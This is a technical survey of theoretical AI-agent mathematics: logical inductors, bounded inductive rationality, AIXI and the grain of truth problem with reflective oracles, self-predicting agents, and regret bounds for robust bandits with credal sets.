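Every logical inductor has the properties in the table if Γ is consistent. Self-trust also requires Γ to represent computable functions. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of claims that a program can write out in polynomial time, however hard they are to prove.

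| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
| Convergence | For every claim φ, the prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), … tend to a limit P∞(φ) |
| Coherence in the limit | P∞ defines a probability measure on the worlds consistent with Γ |
| Timely learning | If every φₙ is a theorem of Γ, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 |
| Calibration | Suppose Γ settles every φₙ. Let wₙ be 0 when Pₙ(φₙ) is outside (a, b), and rise linearly to 1 as the price moves a distance δₙ inside. If the wₙ add up to infinity, the weighted share of theorems among φ₁, …, φₙ has a limit point in [a, b], and any limit it has lies there |
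| Self-trust | Let f(n) be a later day, and let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on that day is at most pₙ, rising linearly to 1 as the price exceeds pₙ by δₙ. Then Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ), up to an error that tends to zero |

The margins δₙ are positive rational numbers that a program can list in polynomial time. In the last row, Eₙ is an expected value computed from the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The thresholds pₙ may depend continuously on past prices, and f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

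The proof that prices converge is short. If the price of φ does not converge, then for some p and ε > 0 it falls below p − ε and rises above p + ε infinitely often. A trader can start buying when the price drops below p − ε/2 and own one full share by the time it reaches p − ε. It then starts selling above p + ε/2 and has nothing left at p + ε. The amounts change continuously with the price, as the rules require, and each full swing earns at least ε. The trader never owns more than one share, so its possible losses are bounded. Infinitely many swings bring unlimited profit, so the trader exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

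Timely learning is the main advance over waiting for proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Γ cannot prove this in general. Γ can still prove it for each input n by running the program, which may take far more than n days. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows. If the price stayed low, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect $1. Where there is no pattern to exploit, prices settle on frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts remote digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 0.1, provided that the claims are only about digits too remote to compute in time.

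Self-trust means roughly that if an agent learns that its later probability for a claim will exceed p, its present probability should be at least p. The agent thus relies on later reasoning it has not seen, which an agent that acts only on proofs cannot do in general because of Löb's theorem. The condition "exceed p" must be a gradual threshold rather than a sharp one. To see why, let φ be the claim that the agent's probability for φ on a later day will be below 0.5. If the agent learns that this probability will be exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so the agent should not trust the later probability. The theorem also covers only the same agent's later probabilities, not those of a successor that reasons differently.

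Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also have a property one might want, that its confidence in a universal claim approaches certainty as it verifies all the claim's instances. For example, for any computable function f, a logical inductor's probability that Γ has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols tends to 1. However, its probability that Γ has no proof of a contradiction of any length stays below 1 in the limit, as it does for every claim that Γ cannot prove.

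Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical claims produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define. The most natural way to weaken the requirements makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. P∞ is likewise definable but not computable, so logical induction computes only the daily prices that approach it.

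### How fast, and at what cost

No computable function can bound how long a logical inductor's prices take to approach 1 for every theorem. Suppose a computable function f(φ, ε) gave, for every theorem φ of Γ, a day after which the price of φ always exceeds 1 − ε. We could then test whether Γ proves any sentence φ by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a positive integer k and a day n > f(φ, 1/k) on which Pₙ(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/k. If φ is a theorem, only the first search ends. If it is not, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search ends. This would decide provability in Γ, which no algorithm can do for theories that can represent computable functions.

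The same argument applies to timely learning, because a sequence that repeats one theorem forever is easy to write out. It would not apply to a bound that also takes the length of the shortest proof as an input, and it might not apply to bounds for narrower classes of claims. Garrabrant and colleagues expect "some tradeoff between the runtime" of the daily prices and the speed at which they converge, and suggest measuring it. As stated, this is a definition problem, because someone must first choose the claims and the measure of speed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks more broadly for upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and for usable estimates of the computation it needs, which is also a definition problem. Levine asks a much more precise question about Löb's theorem: if the shortest proof of □P → P has k symbols, how long can the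 shortest proof of P be?

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds its prices by trying one list of prices after another, and if the combined trader mentions m claims, checking a single list directly means going through up to 2^m assignments of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

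Some of this slowness is unavoidable, because a logical inductor cannot have prices computable in polynomial time. If it did, an efficient trader could compute them too. For each n, let χₙ be the claim that χₙ's own price on day n is below 0.5. The trader computes that price to learn whether χₙ is true, then buys a share if it is true and sells one if it is false. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles χₙ. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, the trader exploits the market with limited risk, which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor.

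A faster logical inductor has to withstand fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues mention limiting traders to time proportional to n², which would give a weaker but faster logical inductor. Their request for an algorithm that is efficient and "usable in practice" is a definition problem, but limiting the traders suggests a more exact question. Is there a market whose prices take at most G(n) steps to compute and that no trader limited to time proportional to g(n) can exploit? For particular functions G and g and a fixed model of computation, this is an existence problem that could be given to a prover as a closed statement. The file would also have to define deductive processes, traders and exploitation, which already have precise definitions on paper.

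### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor does not choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner that focuses on the claims that matter to a choice and refines their probabilities only "well enough for the right decision to become clear". This is a definition problem, because stating it formally would require defining the right decision for an agent whose thinking uses up resources.

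Another difficulty is that an agent has to compare the action it will take with actions it will not take. It could try to use conditional probabilities, dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, where ψ is the statement that the agent takes a certain action. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory Γ plus ψ. But suppose the agent is a program and Γ proves that it does not take the action. Γ plus ψ is then inconsistent, and after some day no world is left in which to value a trader's holdings. No trader can then exploit any market, so the theorem still holds but puts no constraint on the prices conditional on the rejected action. Garrabrant and colleagues want "reasonable answers" to questions about what would follow from a false mathematical claim, but they consider it unclear how well logical inductors provide them, and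 "reasonable" itself still has to be defined.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the difficulty by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. In each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options are undefined. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

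- It does not overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds has no limit point above zero.
- It covers every hypothesis in a given class, such as those computable within a certain time. A hypothesis may promise more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds. Otherwise, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over the tests so far, must then tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which it promises more than the agent's estimate.

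Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in that round and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth 1 and it would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, B would be worth 0 and it would choose A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

A BRIA avoids this problem. The hypothesis "choose A and get 0.5" is always correct, so the agent's estimates must eventually stay at or above 0.5. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must reach 0.5 in the limit, and only choosing A gives any reward. It therefore chooses A in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The hypothesis "choose B and get 1" overestimates the reward by 1 in every test.

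Oesterheld and colleagues also show that computationally bounded agents can meet the criterion. If some option always pays at least l, a BRIA learns to get at least l on average, and if an option pays a random amount with mean μ, it learns to get at least μ. When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including patterns in which their choices are random but correlated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these patterns include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the criterion does not determine which will occur.

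These guarantees hold only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give the best way to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. A more modest goal is a convergence rate for a particular class of hypotheses. One could pose this as an existence problem by asking whether there is a computable BRIA whose average reward after T rounds falls short of l by at most a stated function of T and the hypothesis's position in a list.

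The theory also considers only the current round's reward. An agent that cared about later rounds would run into Kosoy's traps, because the coverage condition makes it test any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts more reward than the agent itself estimates, even if following that hypothesis would be an irreversible mistake. Extending the theory to long-term consequences is a definition problem because it requires deciding which tests an agent may refuse and what benchmark it should still meet.

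## Universal agents that reason about each other

BRIAs consider only the current round's reward. AIXI plans for the whole future, so it needs a probability for everything that might happen. It gets these probabilities from Solomonoff's prior:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

Here ξ(x) is the probability that the observations begin with the sequence x. A hypothesis is any assignment of probabilities to sequences that a program can approximate from below. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Each extra bit in K(ν) halves the weight of ν.

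For AIXI, the hypotheses are environments. Each gives the probability of a percept e (an observation together with a reward r) after a history h and an action a. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum in

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × (γₜ r + V(hae)),

where γₜ is the weight on rewards in round t, and hae is the history h followed by a and e. V is the limit of the values computed for longer and longer finite horizons.

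The choice of universal machine hardly matters for prediction alone. Since ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), predicting with ξ when ν is true adds at most K(ν) bits to the total logarithmic loss of predicting with ν. Changing the machine changes K(ν) by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

### A universal machine that makes AIXI timid

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's actions have no such protection. Suppose the left arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.4 and the right arm always gives 0.6. The "trap" is the false hypothesis that the left arm gives 0.4 but a single pull of the right arm makes the reward 0 forever.

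We can build a universal machine on which the one-bit program 0 runs the trap and every other working program begins with 1111. The trap then has weight 1/2, and all other hypotheses together have at most 1/16. As long as the agent pulls left, the trap predicts every payment correctly, so the odds in its favour never fall below 8 to 1. AIXI therefore values left at no less than 8/9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.36 per round, and right at no more than 1/9 ≈ 0.11. It pulls left for ever and never collects the evidence that would correct its beliefs. For a predictor, the same machine adds only four bits to the maximum loss.

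Pareto optimality does not help defend AIXI, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Every policy meets this condition because, for any policy, some environment rewards exactly what that policy does.

### The grain of truth problem

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains that AIXI's policy is too hard to compute to be part of any of AIXI's hypotheses. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not realizable for the first.

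Game theorists had already encountered this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game, see each other's moves and reply optimally to their beliefs. They showed that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use, then play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small ε by changing strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs over that same class.

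It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best reply to any beliefs over their members. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or forever, and that respond to any defection by defecting from then on. The class of all strategies also contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

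The computable strategies, which seem a natural compromise, also fail. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose that Alice cares only about the current round, that her prior gives positive probability to every computable strategy, and that some deterministic program computes her best reply.

1. Bob can run Alice's program and show the opposite side. This strategy is computable, so Alice's prior gives it some probability w > 0.
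2. Bob wins every round.
3. Alice always shows the side she thinks Bob is more likely to show. Whenever she loses, she had given Bob's actual move a probability of at most 1/2.
4. After n losses in n rounds, her prior probability for Bob's sequence of moves is at most 2^(−n). But it is also at least w, so she can lose at most log₂(1/w) rounds, which contradicts step 2.

If w were 1/1000, Alice could lose at most nine rounds. Adding her true best reply to the class does not solve the problem, because Bob's beliefs must then cover that reply. That changes his best reply, which also has to go into the class, and so on.

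### Programs that ask about themselves

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, escape this regress with a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is a hypothetical source of answers that programs can query. Consider programs that may toss coins, query the oracle and output 0 or 1. A query names a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks roughly whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q such that

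P(T outputs 1 on x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0 on x),

and the answer is always "yes" when p < q and always "no" when p > q. When p = q, the answer may be random.

If T is certain to halt with a valid output, q is the probability that it outputs 1. If T might run forever, the oracle may divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability s, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s, so q = 1 − s.

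- If q > 1/2, the answer must be "yes". Then s = 1 and q = 0, a contradiction.
- If q < 1/2, the answer must be "no". Then s = 0 and q = 1, also a contradiction.
- If q = 1/2, the answer may be random, and s = 1/2 is consistent.

The oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. A fixed-point theorem related to the one used to construct logical inductors' prices shows that some oracle is consistent for all programs at once.

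With such an oracle, a program can find any q to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. It can estimate the values V(α) and V(β) of two actions this way, but it cannot determine from estimates of finite precision whether the values are exactly equal. Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V(α) − V(β)). The player asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and takes α if the answer is "yes" and β if it is "no". If the values are equal, either action is optimal.

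Let P be the class of strategies that programs with this oracle can compute. P contains every computable strategy and, by the construction above, best replies to beliefs that such programs can estimate. It also contains a strategy ζ that can serve as a belief about an unknown opponent. For each strategy σ in P, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least c times the probability that σ gives it.

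### What play converges to

Wyeth and colleagues prove three results about play between such agents.

| What players know | How they play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best replies | An exact Nash equilibrium exists in P |
| A repeated game, each other's moves but not strategies | Best replies to the belief ζ | For every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
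| Neither the game nor that other players exist | Thompson sampling | For every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1 |

A player that uses Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. This fixes the failure to explore in the bandit example, because the player would eventually draw the true environment and pull the right arm. But the guarantee compares the player only with what it can still achieve from its present position. A player that has fallen into one of Kosoy's traps can satisfy it, because no policy does any better from there.

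None of these players is computable, but the Thompson samplers can be limit-computable. That is, a program can output guesses that converge to each of a sampler's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a best reply never needs to be random. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails have exactly the same value.

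Ties also explain why the results do not contradict earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved that several desirable properties of a class of strategies cannot all hold together. One of them requires that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability. P lacks this property because one of its strategies queries the oracle in round t for the t-th program's action and then takes a different one, so it differs from every deterministic program in at least one round.

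Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that players fail to learn to predict each other if small random changes to the payoffs remove all ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to create exact ties in value. That answers the objection, but it also means much of the players' coordination comes from the oracle.

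### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans its own actions but does not predict them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into the site, each time planning to behave properly.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will later act as it predicts. Catt and colleagues assumed that the resulting policy was among those the agent considered possible, but did not construct a case where this holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct one by giving policies and environments access to the same reflective oracle.

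An agent can have consistent beliefs about itself and still choose badly. Suppose an agent wants to get from one island to another and could easily swim there. Once in the water, it would choose to swim. But if it expects that it would let itself drown, it never jumps in, so it never learns that this expectation is wrong.

In the same essay, Wyeth stated a theorem meant to show when self-prediction is enough. The claim is that in a deterministic environment, for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that an agent is within ε of optimal if it assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with its own policy. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as "currently broken" and doubts that it is true as stated.

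The island example shows how it can fail. An agent that stays put may be 99% sure of a hypothesis that describes both its surroundings and its policy. This hypothesis predicts that the agent will not jump, so the agent can evaluate jumping using only the other 1% of its beliefs. If most of that 1% predicts drowning, the agent stays put. The same would happen if the remainder were only 0.001%.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that a technical condition excluding such cases holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this with a Solomonoff prior that contains dogmatic beliefs like those in the bandit example. Their counterexample covers agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead. If the number of steps grows without limit, their convergence theorem no longer needs the condition.

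### An oracle for a single predictor

Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative to reflective oracles. They treat an agent and its surroundings as one program, which they call a universe, and define a predictor

ρ(h) = Σ w_M × λ_M(h), summed over programs M.

Here λ_M(h) is the probability that M's output begins with h, and w_M is M's prior weight. The programs may query an oracle, but only about whether, after history h, ρ gives probability greater than p to the next bit being b. As before, the answer may be random only when that probability equals p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

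Programs that run forever without output add nothing to ρ's predictions, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary outputs. But using ρ requires all agents to share the same prior, and each program to limit in advance how many queries it makes per output bit. The agents can therefore look only finitely many steps ahead, though they may look further as time passes.

These agents need not converge to a Nash equilibrium, because they treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to choose the same action, so it cooperates. Unlike FairBot, it does not need to read the other program's code. The convergence theorem guarantees only that each agent eventually acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, and that its observations do not contradict those beliefs. Its beliefs about actions it never takes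 may still be wrong.

### Four exact questions

AIXI pursues rewards, but a designer may care about whole histories. Let u be a continuous function that gives every infinite history a utility between 0 and 1, where each round allows finitely many actions and percepts. Then we can always write u as a sum of bounded, non-negative rewards. To prove this, let each round's reward be the amount by which that round raises the lowest utility still possible. By continuity, these rewards add up to u minus its minimum, so adding the minimum to the first reward gives u.

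A second question is exactly how far AIXI is from being computable. Logicians measure this with a hierarchy in which Δ₁ contains the computable functions, Δ₂ contains the limit-computable ones, and each further level allows one more nested limit. AIXI is in Δ₄ but not in Δ₁, and a policy within ε of it can be in Δ₂. Fixing the universal machine, the discounts and a tie-breaking rule makes "AIXI is in Δ₃" a fully specified mathematical statement.

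Different reflective oracles give different classes P. Wyeth and colleagues show that all of these classes contain every probability measure that a program can estimate to any requested precision, and ask whether they have any other measure in common. This too is a closed statement, and a standard theorem from computability theory suggests that the answer is no. The reflective oracles form a non-empty compact set, and a program can detect any violation of the conditions that define it. By the theorem, for any uncomputable object, such a set has a member that cannot be used to compute that object. Someone would still have to extend the theorem from yes-or-no answers to probabilities, and a formalization for a theorem prover would also have to define programs with random oracles.

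The last question is whether every limit-computable solution to the grain of truth problem that covers all estimable measures comes from programs with a reflective oracle. This needs a definition of "comes from" to become a closed statement. The predictor ρ would be a useful test. Whether a given prior determines ρ uniquely is another closed statement, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know the answer.

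### Solved or still open

Wyeth and colleagues call their result "a formal and general solution to the full grain of truth problem". Kosoy and Pathak (2026) write in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the problem "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles".

Wyeth and colleagues want a class that contains all computable strategies and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the class. They allow the class to include uncomputable strategies, and by this standard they have solved the problem. Kosoy and Pathak instead want "a general and natural class" that contains its own learner. They do not define "natural" or explain why reflective oracles fall short, so their version is a problem of finding the right definition.

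One plausible reason for their judgment is that their paper is about learners that run in polynomial time, while no computer can run an agent that needs a reflective oracle. Another is that the players must share the same oracle, since with different ones, each may use a strategy outside the other's class. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

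The class of polynomial-time strategies fails for the same reason as the computable one, because if Alice's best reply runs in polynomial time, so does Bob's strategy of showing the opposite side. Kosoy and Pathak instead allow hypotheses that describe the other player only partially. In their robust bandits, each hypothesis leaves part of the environment unspecified, and the learner competes with the best reward it could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true.

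## Regret bounds for learners whose models are only partly right

Partial hypotheses are useful because an agent usually cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains it. Suppose a robot can do a million steps of computation per second and tests its hypotheses by running them as simulations. An exact simulation of its room has to reproduce the robot's own million steps plus everything else in the room, which takes more computation than the robot has. Simulating a second robot of the same kind raises the same difficulty.

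When a problem is not realizable, learning theorists usually rely on agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy in a fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak object that in bandit problems the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, which makes these guarantees useless for large classes. Partial hypotheses instead allow a household robot's model to assign fixed probabilities to how objects move and specify only a range of possibilities for what people do.

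### Credal sets and guaranteed reward

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates incomplete beliefs with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability q of drawing red from the second urn explains this. The two bets on that urn would be worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to 100, so they can't both be worth less than the $50 that each bet on the first urn is worth.

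A credal set that allows every q from 0.4 to 0.6 does explain it. In the worst case, each bet on the second urn has an expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for the first. Randomising never helps an agent that uses a single distribution, but an agent with this credal set can do better by tossing a coin to choose the colour, since it then expects $50 whatever the urn contains.

In general, an option a has the value

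min over P in K of E_P[r(a, y)],

where K is the credal set, y the outcome and r the reward. Theorists take credal sets to be closed and convex because adding mixtures or limits of distributions already in the set does not change this minimum.

### The game, round by round

In a robust bandit, a hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The best reward per round that a player could guarantee if it knew h is

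v(h) = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

Before play starts, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from a class H. The learner knows H and r, but not h*. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks a distribution P from h*(x), and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from P.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

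The regret after T rounds is

R_T = T × v(h*) − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Suppose that under one hypothesis the left arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right arm with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A second hypothesis swaps the arms. Under either hypothesis, the better arm guarantees an expected 0.4 per round. If both arms pay half the time, the learner can never tell which hypothesis is true, but it has no regret relative to that guarantee because it earns an average of 0.5 per round whichever arm it chooses.

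This benchmark is modest. If the first hypothesis is true and the adversary always uses 0.7 for left and 0.4 for right, a learner that always pulls right has no regret, although pulling left would have earned it 0.3 more per round. The benchmark rises when the class contains more precise hypotheses. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a regret bound for the whole class holds against each of them, so the learner earns nearly as much as the highest amount any of them guarantees.

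### From traffic lights to environments with states

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make an unknown but constant average number of leisure trips, and the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Stochastic bandit methods require a fixed distribution for each arm, so they don't apply when the split changes. Adversarial bandit methods drop that requirement, but they need either few arms or a reward that varies smoothly with the arm, and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light passes some threshold. A credal set can fix the average number of trips without specifying the split.

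Kosoy proved a regret bound for hypotheses of this linear kind, in which equations constrain the average outcome. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT).

Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and W is the dimension of the space in which the constraints take their values. The number s is the sine of an angle between the constraints and the boundary of the possible outcomes, and R is a generalised condition number, which roughly measures how errors grow. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, so there can be infinitely many. In some cases where the best arm beats the others by a clear margin, the regret grows only as log T.

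Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduced Z² to Z, which matches the dependence in ordinary linear bandits. Their method also covers hypotheses that are not linear. It measures how far a learner can avoid choosing between reward and information. Let ĥ be the learner's current estimate, p a distribution over arms, and γ a price for information. Define

F(γ) = min over p of max over h in H of [v(h) − E(reward under ĥ) − γ × E(D²)].

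Here D is a distance from ĥ(x) to h(x), which is zero if every distribution in ĥ(x) also belongs to h(x). In that case, outcomes that fit ĥ give no evidence against h. A good p ensures that if the learner would lose a lot under some h, it would also quickly notice that h differs from ĥ. The decision-estimation coefficient at accuracy ε is the minimum over γ > 0 of max(F(γ), 0) + γε², for the least favourable ĥ.

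Apart from estimation error, the regret is at most about 2T times this coefficient, evaluated at ε close to 1/√T. A coefficient proportional to ε therefore gives regret of about √T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T^q for any fixed q < 1.

The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea inspired partly by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's predictions do not fit that hypothesis. The bettors' total wealth stays constant, so the bettor for the true hypothesis cannot keep winning, and the predictions must eventually fit that hypothesis.

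Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. Without this bettor, the market could overestimate the reward forever while remaining consistent with the true hypothesis. For example, if the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm actually pays 0.8, the market could keep predicting 0.9.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to Markov decision processes in which an adversary chooses the probabilities of the next state and reward from a credal set. With S states, A actions and T episodes of L steps each, their regret bound is L√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was L²(SAT²)^(1/3), but one factor of L comes from a looser limit on rewards. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The new algorithm is also not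 computationally efficient.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and the length of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α > 0. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would not be enough, because a slow learner could then put off each long calculation until enough rounds had passed for it to count as polynomial in T.

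In this game, arms x and outcomes y are points in balls, and the reward is a·x + b·y. A hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy Bx + Cy + d = 0. The planes these equations describe must also not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball, because when a plane barely touches a ball, a tiny error in its position greatly changes where the two meet.

Let w be the vector (1, x, y). The constraints are linear in w, so the vectors that satisfy them form a subspace, which the learner has to discover from noisy outcomes. It records what it knows as an ellipsoid, the set of w with wᵀM⁻¹w ≤ 1 for a matrix M. At the start, M is the identity matrix divided by n, and the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1/√n, too small to contain any w. The simpler of the two algorithms plays in blocks of n rounds:

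1. If some arm has no outcome whose vector w lies in the ellipsoid, choose that arm.
2. Otherwise, find each arm's lowest reward among the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and choose the arm for which this is highest.
3. Play the arm for n rounds, average the outcomes, and let w̄ be the vector for that average.
4. If w̄ lies outside the ellipsoid, add w̄w̄ᵀ to M, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄. Call such a block informative. Otherwise leave M alone.

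The learner is optimistic, because the ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary could choose but has not yet used.

Few blocks are informative. Each one multiplies the determinant of M, which is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume, by 1 + w̄ᵀM⁻¹w̄, and this is more than 2. But if both balls have radius 1, the squared length of w̄ is at most 3, so J informative blocks add at most 3J to the sum of M's eigenvalues. If w has q coordinates, it follows that

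2^J ≤ (1 + 3nJ/q)^q,

and J can grow only in proportion to q log n. For q = 3 and n = 10,000, there are at most 57 informative blocks.

An informative block may go badly in every round, so it can cost an amount proportional to n. In an uninformative block, the average outcome lies in the ellipsoid, so the average reward is at least the score that the arm received in step 2. Averaging n outcomes leaves noise of about 1/√n, which keeps every point of the ellipsoid within about 1/√n of the true subspace. The winning score is therefore at most about 1/√n below v(h*). Such a block loses about n × 1/√n = √n, and at most T/n of them lose T/√n between them. The total regret is about

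n log n + T/√n.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. Ignoring logarithms, the two are equal when n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of about T^(2/3).

### Stopping a block early

The first learner finishes every block, even when the early outcomes already lie far outside the ellipsoid. The second one checks the average after each round. It also takes account of outcomes outside the ellipsoid by scoring each arm as

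min over y of [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)], where p(x, y) = wᵀM⁻¹w.

The penalty p is large for outcomes unlike anything seen so far. With high probability, an outcome's reward falls short of its arm's guarantee by at most c√p, where c grows only logarithmically with T. Since λp + c²/(4λ) − c√p is a square, c√p is at most λp + c²/(4λ). For the arm with the highest score, this leads to

v(h*) − r(x, y) ≤ λp(x, y) + c²/(4λ) for every outcome y.

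After n rounds of a block with average outcome ȳ, the block's regret is therefore at most λ × np(x, ȳ) + nc²/(4λ). The learner can compute np(x, ȳ) and ends the block as soon as this number reaches 1. The block lasts about ten rounds if p stays near 0.1 and about a thousand if p stays near 0.001.

The learner then adds n × w̄w̄ᵀ to M, which at least doubles the determinant, so there are only about log T blocks. Each block adds about λ to the regret, however long it is, and each round adds about 1/λ. The total is roughly λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T gives regret of about √T. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because the game includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a lower bound.

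Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the leading terms are T^(2/3) = 10,000 and √T = 1,000. They describe growth rates rather than losses to expect in practice, because the constants and logarithms are large. With one-dimensional arms and outcomes and rewards between −1 and 1, both of the paper's explicit bounds exceed 2 million, the most any learner could lose over that many rounds.

To choose an arm, the learner must maximise over x a minimum over y. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single quadratic problem. This problem is not convex, but the second learner's version has only six quadratic constraints in any number of dimensions. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

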